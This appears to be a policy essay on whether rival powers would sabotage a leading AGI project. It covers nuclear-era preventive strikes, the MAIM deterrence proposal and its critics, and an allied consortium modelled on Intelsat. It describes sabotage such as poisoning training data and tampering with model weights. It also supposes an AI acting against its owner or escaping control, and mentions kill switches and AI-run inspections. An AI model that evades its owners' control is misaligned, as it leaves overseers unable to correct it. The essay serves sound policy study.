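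The American debate about China in 1963 and 1964 is the closest historical case of a nuclear power deciding whether to stop another great power from getting the bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was alarmed by China's program, and in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also considered air strikes and covert sabotage. A State Department study by Robert Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that an attack would probably only delay the program. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later.

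The American officials held back even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. They expected the Chinese bomb to shift power only modestly and an attack to delay it only temporarily. The size of the shift and the length of the delay are both variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework. The officials were right about the shift, since the United States kept its position in Asia after China acquired nuclear weapons. They might have attacked if they had expected the bomb to shift power as much as some Americans now expect superintelligence to.

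In 1969, after border clashes, the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. By then China had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs, though it had few means of delivering them. The Soviets did not attack. Historians still argue about how much the Chinese bombs influenced that decision, because Washington had also made its disapproval clear.

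On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to show that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb, and only the Gulf War and international inspectors stopped it. The attack therefore delayed Iraq but made it more determined. If an attack on an American project had the same effect, it could turn a loosely organised effort by several companies into a wartime programme.

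Syria is the most favourable precedent for an attacker. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria had built with North Korean help. Israel had first asked President Bush to destroy it. He refused because American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme. Israel then kept silent about its attack for more than ten years, so that Syria's president would not feel obliged to retaliate. Syria cleared the site, denied that it had built a reactor and is not known to have built another. The attack worked because Syria had only one reactor, depended on foreign help for it and was militarily weak, none of which would be true of an American AGI project.

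Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known covert attack. It damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) argues that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while the worm was supposed to be holding it back, and that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses. Neither the United States nor Israel officially admitted responsibility, and Iran did not go to war over the attack.

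The open attacks on Iran began on 13 June 2025, when Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists and military commanders. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and another site at Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so outsiders knew less about the programme than before the attacks. It is too early to say whether Iran's leaders now want a bomb more than they did, though they have another reason to want one. The attacks did not bring peace either, and the data centres in the Gulf were bombed nine months later.

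In these cases, bombing and hacking usually delayed a programme by a few months to a few years. That can be too short for an attacker who wants to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons, but it might be enough for one who only wants to catch up in an AI race. But an AI project with copies of its models elsewhere may recover faster than a nuclear programme with a damaged reactor.

The attackers also had little reason to fear a nuclear response, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did China in 1964. The closest exception was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards the Dimona reactor in Israel, which is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons. But Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition, and the missiles did no serious damage. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 also took place during a war, and Russia did not respond with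 nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal does not seem to protect a country's military facilities from every kind of attack, but no state has openly launched a preventive attack on a nuclear power's homeland in peacetime.

### What players do in simulations

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND wargames in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' sense of urgency depended on how they defined AGI.

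This is direct but limited evidence that beliefs drive behaviour. The participants considered the same scenario but disagreed about what the technology would do. They were advising Washington, however, so the exercise is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would reason. An aggressive recommendation could also fall well short of an attack.

Intelligence Rising is an older exercise in which players make decisions for governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. They reported that races were destabilising, that cybersecurity played a critical part, and that players often reached international agreements which then came under strain. These findings would fit a world in which excluded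 powers steal and sabotage while they negotiate. However, the evidence consists of the organisers' impressions, and the game was designed to explore futures in which AI becomes extremely powerful, so it cannot show how governments would behave if they doubted that AI would become so powerful.

A third study had a stronger design, though it did not involve AGI. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether teams had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether their own system had a weakness. Teams that feared a weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Overconfidence in the cyber weapon led teams that had it to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

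That result counts against Kreps's view that uncertainty is the main danger. Players who didn't know whether their defences would hold were fairly cautious, while those who felt sure of their advantage took the risks. If real governments behave similarly, an excluded power that merely feared an American AGI might hold back, while one whose hackers claimed to have found a way into the project might attack. The owner of a new AGI could be overconfident too, especially if the system had told its generals that a strike would work.

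## Could mutual threats of sabotage keep everyone from racing?

An excluded power that would not dare to attack an AGI project might still threaten to. If every great power expected its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, perhaps none would make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published a proposal based on this hope in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first can expect destruction in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time and has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

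MAIM is partly a forecast that states will sabotage rival projects that frighten them, and partly advice to make the threat of sabotage orderly enough to keep the peace. The forecast is easier to believe, since governments already hack each other. There is much less reason to think the threats would stop anyone from racing.

### The case against an American Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the kind of project the USCC recommended. They picture Washington using emergency powers to send AI chips to a desert compound, where leading researchers would try to build superintelligence before anyone else. Satellites could find the compound and missiles could reach it. Many of the best researchers are Chinese citizens, so the project would have to admit them or do without them. Above all, the plan assumes that China would do nothing while the Americans built something that might give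 them power over China or escape everyone's control.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety tests would not be enough to calm Beijing, because an AI that obeyed its American owner would still threaten China. This argument is strongest against a project whose founders announce that they mean to win a race. The paper does not show that China would react the same way to a cautious project with published limits on its military use.

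### From spying to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to begin quietly and escalate if the rival carries on. Spies would find out what the rival was building. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, could then tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories, while hackers could spoil a training run so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. Missile strikes would come next, although Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

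They also think that the owner of a very large project could not protect it. Nobody can reliably defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be hard to cool, and upgrading its chips would be nearly impossible. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it, and saboteurs would have years to interfere with its construction.

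Because of this vulnerability, they call MAIM the default. States would not have to sign a treaty, only notice that each could wreck the others' projects. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three wrote that they "expect it will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Their prediction depends on governments coming to share their beliefs about AI.

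### Keeping the threats orderly

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could shield itself might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM would need similar measures to keep it stable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that each government explain what it would do and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. It also calls for better cyber weapons, to give leaders an option before missiles. Companies would build their largest data centres far from cities, and stricter controls on chip smuggling would keep dangerous AI away from groups that threats might not deter. Inspectors would help to distinguish a data centre that runs chatbots from one that trains a destabilising model. Eventually, AI systems might do the inspections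 and report only whether a site obeys the rules.

A national AGI project would only partly suit MAIM. Its single site would be easy to watch and attack, but its secrecy would conflict with MAIM, which requires the owner to leave spies and saboteurs some chance of getting in.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find none of them clearly present in MAIM.

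| Feature | Nuclear weapons | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A launch | A judgement that the rival's AI has become too dangerous |
| Warning | Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight | A dangerous training run may look like any other |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | Hackers can hide or imitate someone else |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons would survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether the victim could still respond |
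| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Uncertain, perhaps only a delay |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing by themselves | An advanced AI might act against its owner |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have heard of them |

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered this and other criticisms in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They think the comparison holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts beforehand to stop a project it fears, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the state under threat need not know who would sabotage it, only that somebody probably would.

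The argument about retaliation has some merit, but Iran is a poor example because the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites after years of threats had failed to deter it.

### Could rivals see the danger point coming?

MAIM requires governments to notice when a rival's project is becoming dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms or more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much, and satellites can't see them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said that it had surprised them, even though DeepSeek was not a secret organisation.

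Arnold worries that a government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might fail to notice a new kind of model. Each government would also know that the other might panic, which would give both a reason to strike early.

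False alarms could outnumber correct ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival's project is close to the danger point. Intelligence agencies would notice a real danger 80 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. In 1,000 such years, they would raise 40 correct alarms (80 percent of 50) and 95 false ones (10 percent of 950). About 70 percent of the alarms would be false, and the agencies would still miss one real danger in five.

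Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think there would be time to react. The event they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Some people think this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. They also expect inspections to give both sides better information.

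Their first reply is only partly right. Governments would have poor information in any race, but MAIM also commits them to act on it. A government that has promised to sabotage a dangerous project would lose face by waiting for better intelligence, whereas one that has made no threat could wait without that loss.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspectors. David Abecassis describes a problem with this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it, and it wants the inspectors in order to find that out. Abecassis sees one way around this, which is to demand inspections by threatening targets unconnected with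 dangerous AI, but he thinks states would resist such blackmail.

### Where would the red line be?

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be a useless red line because nobody could say exactly when a project had crossed it. They propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion instead, which they picture as a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late and is too hard to define. AI already helps people do AI research, and he expects it to speed them up smoothly. If AI did 30 percent of a laboratory's research one year, 60 percent the next and 90 percent the year after, China might object to the last figure. But it would already have tolerated the first two, and the Americans could say they had only continued what everyone was doing. An ordinary improvement in programming skill could also bring a model most of the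 way to automated research without anybody aiming for that.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. If talks failed to make the limits clear, an early act of sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far.

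Vague laws work partly because a court eventually decides what "reasonable" means, and both sides accept the ruling. Under MAIM, each government would judge its own complaints. The power grid is a better example, but turning off a country's electricity is an unmistakable act, unlike training a slightly better model.

Using sabotage as a warning also conflicts with secrecy, one of MAIM's main attractions. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert attacks because training runs often go wrong on their own, so the victim may not suspect anything. But a company that blames a failed run on a software bug has not received a warning, and if the attackers reveal themselves, they invite retaliation.

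Wang's new job leading Meta Superintelligence Labs shows how hard the line would be to apply. The job doesn't contradict his earlier position, since he and his co-authors favoured vigorous American competition in AI. But a Chinese analyst would have to decide whether a group with that name was making the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM forbids.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are far easier for outsiders to monitor than a research method. The drawbacks would be large, because ordinary customers use the same chips and buildings, and he accepts that the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Governments seem unlikely to threaten each other over data centres that they are now competing to attract.

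### Would sabotage do more than delay a project?

In an early critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or defied it and was sabotaged, so a determined government may as well try.

Defiance does cost something, because the state has to pay for a project that it may lose. Suppose that a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. The project is worth attempting as long as

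(1 − s) × 100 > 10,

which is true for any s below 0.9. Sabotage would have to work more than nine times in ten to put the government off. Now suppose that the saboteurs also threaten to do 40 units of damage elsewhere in the country, whether or not the project survives. The government then needs (1 − s) × 100 > 50, so a 50 percent chance of stopping the project is enough to deter it.

Abecassis likewise argues that preventing a project from succeeding is a fairly restrained form of deterrence, but that it works only if failure is almost certain. Sabotage probably can't make failure that certain, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can go back to the last good one. To deter a government that expects to rule the world if it succeeds, the saboteurs would have to threaten wider harm, which makes war more likely.

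He has a little evidence from tabletop exercises. In those he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. He has not yet seen a team halt AI development by hacking or even by missile strikes, although he admits that the sample is small. This is because sabotage that undoes only part of a project's progress delays it without stopping it. If saboteurs undo half of every month's work, a 12-month project takes 24 months. To stop it, they would have to undo all of its progress for as long as it continues.

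Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A rival that insisted on racing would have to spend money on protection, which would leave less for research. Threats against intelligence recursion in particular might steer the rival towards slower and less risky methods. If it refused talks and kept racing despite mild sabotage, everyone would know it wanted dominance.

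That defence is sensible, but it supports only the more modest claim that sabotage could slow a race and discourage its most reckless methods, not the claim that it would stop great powers from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect states to back down when they face the full range of threats, but the most powerful of those threats are also the hardest to believe.

### What if progress no longer needed giant data centres?

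A saboteur can corrupt a training run or bomb a building, but would struggle to eliminate a better algorithm, which may be stored on a hundred laptops. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but could hardly stop it permanently. If sabotage held back the largest training runs, researchers would keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips and to spread training across many sites.

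Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. A training run that needs a million chips today would need about 111,000 in two years and 37,000 in three. A government that had agreed, under threat, not to carry out the million-chip run could eventually do the same training in an ordinary-looking data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this objection directly. They emphasise that the most advanced AI now needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide. They add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that states that valued the balance might agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stayed visible.

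The defenders have the stronger argument for now, because nobody has shown that a scattered network of ordinary computers can match the best laboratories. But their case would weaken over time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold only for some years, until states had a more stable and verifiable arrangement. They and their critics therefore agree that MAIM is temporary, but disagree about whether the great powers would use the time to build that arrangement.

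The objection also matters more for the danger of losing control of an AI than for the danger of domination. If the largest projects benefit from better algorithms too, a small hidden project may reach today's level without overtaking them. It would then not dominate anybody, but it could still build an AI that its makers could not control.

### Would a nuclear power let it happen?

The United States might answer sabotage with force, and fear of retaliation might deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination through superintelligence than risk nuclear war now. Wildeford and Delaney also think that domestic politics could keep an American president from negotiating, because opponents would call any concession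 a surrender to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja mostly respond that sabotage can be legitimate self-defence, because an attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. Critics note that most people regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

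Perhaps it will, but a government decides whether to retaliate based on what it believes at the time. Hendrycks and Khoja's best example of ambiguous deterrence, the American power grid, doesn't easily support their case either. If a vague nuclear threat has protected the grid from hackers, the owner of an AGI project could use a similar threat to protect it from them.

This difficulty does not apply to every act of sabotage. China could probably corrupt an American training run without starting a war, and Mueller thinks limited or ambiguous attacks carry little risk of a nuclear response. But MAIM still has a problem, because the threats China could most safely carry out would mainly cause delay, while its leaders would be most afraid to order the attacks that might stop a project for years.

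### What would be left against a hardened project?

A government that took MAIM seriously might try to escape it. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do so by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. They call the strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination, and it would keep an American victory possible.

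Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think protecting a project from sabotage could make matters worse. A state project would have strong security, and might use thousands of AI systems to find and repair the flaws that hackers depend on. Even during wars, cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged a chosen target. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, and a mistake about which data centre held the dangerous model could lead to nuclear war. Delaney mentions a more extreme option, exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and the power grid across the country.

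Hendrycks and Khoja share the worry about hardening and cite it as a reason to adopt MAIM. They want states to avoid protective measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

Leaving a project open to sabotage is a lot to ask of its owner, because the defences that keep out Chinese saboteurs also keep out thieves. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (IAPS, December 2025), Delaney writes that someone who preferred Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to an American race would advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into the project and would not need missiles to stop it. Few American officials would tell Congress that they had left the country's most valuable secret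 within reach of foreign spies to reassure rival governments.

The objection therefore seems stronger than the reply. A rival might start hardening its project for reasons unrelated to a bid for dominance, yet Hendrycks and Khoja say that if it hardened the project and refused to negotiate despite mild sabotage, it would confirm its hostile intentions.

### One estimate of the odds

In the same essay, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

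He describes the result, 25 percent, as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But his second step already includes the delay, so by his figures the chance of a six-month delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that China sabotages American AI and Washington then gives in. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and Washington refuses to stop.

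These are one researcher's self-described guesses. They are still useful because they show that, even on fairly favourable assumptions, a believer in MAIM has to accept two cases in which sabotage leads to confrontation for every three in which it leads to restraint.

### Alternatives that do not rely on threats

Mazarr proposes a different approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM would produce what he and his RAND colleagues call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. He also thinks it misunderstands why the Cold War stayed peaceful. Neither superpower could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, so neither gained by going first, whereas under MAIM everyone stays permanently ready to go first.

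He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would be open about its posture, avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others, gather better intelligence about foreign AI, and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which means hiding, dispersing and defending the country's AI infrastructure, and preparing the rest of society for accidents and for attacks by criminals or terrorists.

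The promises would be easy to break, and Mazarr admits that they could not remove the distrust between the two countries. Stability would have to depend mainly on resilience. That might succeed if, as he expects, superintelligence arrives through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its military use. No country would then face a moment when defeat looked certain. If he is wrong and one country suddenly pulls far ahead, hardened data centres would protect that country and frighten the others.

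Sudden progress would also be bad for MAIM because rivals might not notice it in time. MAIM is suited to AI progress that is fast enough to threaten domination but slow enough for foreign governments to detect the danger and agree on what they have seen. Delaney similarly thinks a transition lasting months to years would be most likely to let China respond.

Mazarr's plan is also hard to combine with the long lead that American advocates of centralization want from a national AGI project, because he wants both sides to be confident that neither will fall decisively behind. China could adopt his advice on resilience, but with so much less computing power it could not count on keeping up.

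The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, requires less of other countries. In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack survives the first strike, so its commanders do not have to rush to fire. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of AGI in a similar way, whoever develops it first and however quickly. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter any weapons a rival's AI produced.

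A government can start such preparations alone, whereas MAIM works only if its rivals also believe in it. An excluded power could prepare in the same way, and if it felt confident of surviving an American AGI, it would have less reason to attack. But the Rideout strategy would do nothing to slow a reckless project, so it addresses the danger of war better than that of an uncontrolled AI.

### Has any government adopted the idea?

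Mazarr says neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in MAIM's terms. American officials and executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most of the reports he relies on, Chinese experts do not expect China to suddenly face defeat.

The language of American policy points away from MAIM. "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, urged Washington to say clearly how it would treat a rival's destabilising AI project. Four months later, the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. A government can want to win and also prepare to sabotage others, and the agencies responsible would keep those preparations secret. But a secret plan deters nobody, so MAIM would not exist even if both countries had one.

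Abecassis asks why states have not yet gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop each other's AI progress. Most likely, their leaders do not yet believe that AGI would be decisive. He wants researchers to work out what would change these states' behaviour.

The people debating how China would behave under MAIM mostly write from American and European institutions, which weakens an argument that depends on Chinese beliefs. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese scholar Li Yan thinks no country can monopolise AI. A government that shared this view would also have little reason to threaten sabotage, because it would see no monopoly to prevent.

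That could change quickly after a frightening demonstration, and states might then threaten sabotage before they had agreed on the rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that in a crisis someone always lacks information that everyone else has. If Beijing adopted MAIM and Washington had never taken it seriously, an American president could read a Chinese warning about a training run as a bluff, and the sabotage that followed as an unprovoked attack.

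## Would a consortium of US allies provoke less than a purely American project?

If governments cannot rely on threats of sabotage to prevent a race, they might change who owns the leading project. A consortium of American allies would spread control over several governments, so Washington could not use AGI however it liked. That should reassure the allies, but it might reassure China much less, because the consortium would include most of the countries that can make advanced chips or the machines that print them.

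### Forethought's plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an unusually concrete plan for such a consortium and includes a draft treaty. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The plan's author calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

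The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other governments and large companies could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its membership might keep China from joining. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the research. The author wants the project to hold at least a short monopoly, so that it could pause for a few months if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

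Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent together. Later investors could buy another 23 percent, though companies' shares would carry no votes. The last 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", roughly those that stay out of the AGI race. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it could not deploy a model without the consent of at least five other founders.

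A president who lost a vote might ignore it, so the plan also includes physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

The author is only tentatively in favour, and calls the details "almost certainly off-base". A consortium might be slow and bureaucratic, which could let competitors overtake it or lead to bad decisions about safety. More members would make secrets harder to keep. A consortium would also concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The author also concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations, which could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought's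 *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the plan and related notes, says the organisation does not currently plan to pursue most of this research further.

### The satellite consortium and its Soviet rival

In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory, and his government hoped that a global satellite network would win over developing countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) stresses that Washington chose to share control of the network under little foreign pressure. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology.

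In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, and its share was guaranteed not to fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed some European support for those decisions.

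The Americans had promised to renegotiate these terms later, expecting to lose influence when they did, and they kept the promise. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and took day-to-day management away from an American company. Britain had fared much worse with Roosevelt's promise on nuclear research.

In June 1964, Soviet delegates told American officials in Switzerland that they had assumed since 1962 that joint work by the two countries would lead to a global system, and complained that the American plan was discriminatory. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. American officials could easily give a Chinese delegation the same answer about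 AGI.

Moscow received an invitation to join Intelsat, but membership would have given it 0.5 percent of the votes. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified intelligence memorandum, lists two further Soviet objections. Intelsat aimed to be the world's single commercial system, which Soviet officials saw as hostile to their own satellites, and its membership rules kept out China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam. In 1967 Moscow proposed an alternative, Intersputnik, which it and its partners formally founded in November 1971. Each member had one vote, although only the Soviet Union had the satellites and rockets.

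By May 1972 Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, while its rival Intelsat had 83. Intelsat had seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations, and the Soviet Union was still testing a prototype. The CIA expected Intersputnik to be used mainly to exchange television programmes and improve the Warsaw Pact's military communications.

Intersputnik did the West little harm. The CIA thought Soviet hostility towards Intelsat was turning into a wish for limited cooperation. When the two governments upgraded the hotline between Washington and Moscow, each agreed to build a ground station that could use the other's satellites. Soviet officials also asked whether they could use spare capacity on their Intelsat station commercially.

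### Are satellites a fair comparison?

Forethought uses Intelsat mainly to show that allies can agree quickly to share a valuable technology, and the history supports that. Intelsat is much weaker evidence about how a rival would react to a consortium. The Soviet Union launched its own communications satellite in April 1965 and might have built a separate network even without Intelsat. It is impossible to know how Moscow would have responded to the likely alternative, a private American monopoly run by AT&T, so the case cannot show that sharing control with allies made the Soviet response milder.

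The Soviet Union also lost little by staying out. Most of its long-distance calls were domestic, and the Americans could not use a telephone network to disarm it. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, separate from the telephone network, whereas the same AGI could both design medicines and plan cyberattacks. A state that stayed out of an AGI consortium might therefore fear for its survival.

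Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Washington would have gained little by breaking its promise to renegotiate. An AGI project might instead increase the American lead, and Forethought acknowledges that Washington could then be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

China is also a stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellites. A Chinese equivalent of Intersputnik would begin with many more customers than the original did, because people all over the world already build on Chinese models.

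Allies could have more leverage in an AGI consortium than they had in satellite communications. The United States needed them to assign radio frequencies and host ground stations, but it could build the satellites alone. It cannot yet make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Allies that supply something the project cannot replace could insist on more than a token vote, which would give excluded powers a better reason to take those allies seriously.

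### How an allied project might look from Beijing

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) ranks private, national and American-led allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including peacefulness and avoiding a hostile race, and the national project comes last on those two. Belfield reasons that other states would fear a single government using AI against their security and independence, and might respond by racing or threatening conflict. He argues that several democratic governments could signal peaceful intentions more convincingly, and that a clearer lead would give them less reason to hurry. The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate.

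Belfield's other proposals show why Beijing might disagree. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants an agreement barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing the most advanced chips. The allies could enforce it because many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

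Under Forethought's plan, Washington would similarly benefit from a promise by chip-making countries not to supply states that lack good standing, potentially including China and Russia. American chip restrictions now change with politics, but a treaty among suppliers would be harder to relax. Chinese leaders might see it as a permanent blockade, and they already have a large programme to escape the current restrictions.

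Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival's fear of domination combines three beliefs: that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. A consortium could therefore make China more confident that nobody would misuse AGI, but also more certain that the other side would get it first.

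Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 50, 60 and 50 percent for a purely American project. The chance of domination is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 percent. A consortium with more money and chips might raise the second figure to 80 percent. If Beijing thought the allies would restrain Washington, and so lowered the third figure, the chance of misuse, to 20 percent, the chance of domination would fall to 8 percent. If it thought they would nearly always give in, and lowered the chance of misuse only to 45 percent, the chance of domination would rise to 18 percent. With these invented numbers, the consortium is less frightening only if the chance of misuse falls below 37.5 percent.

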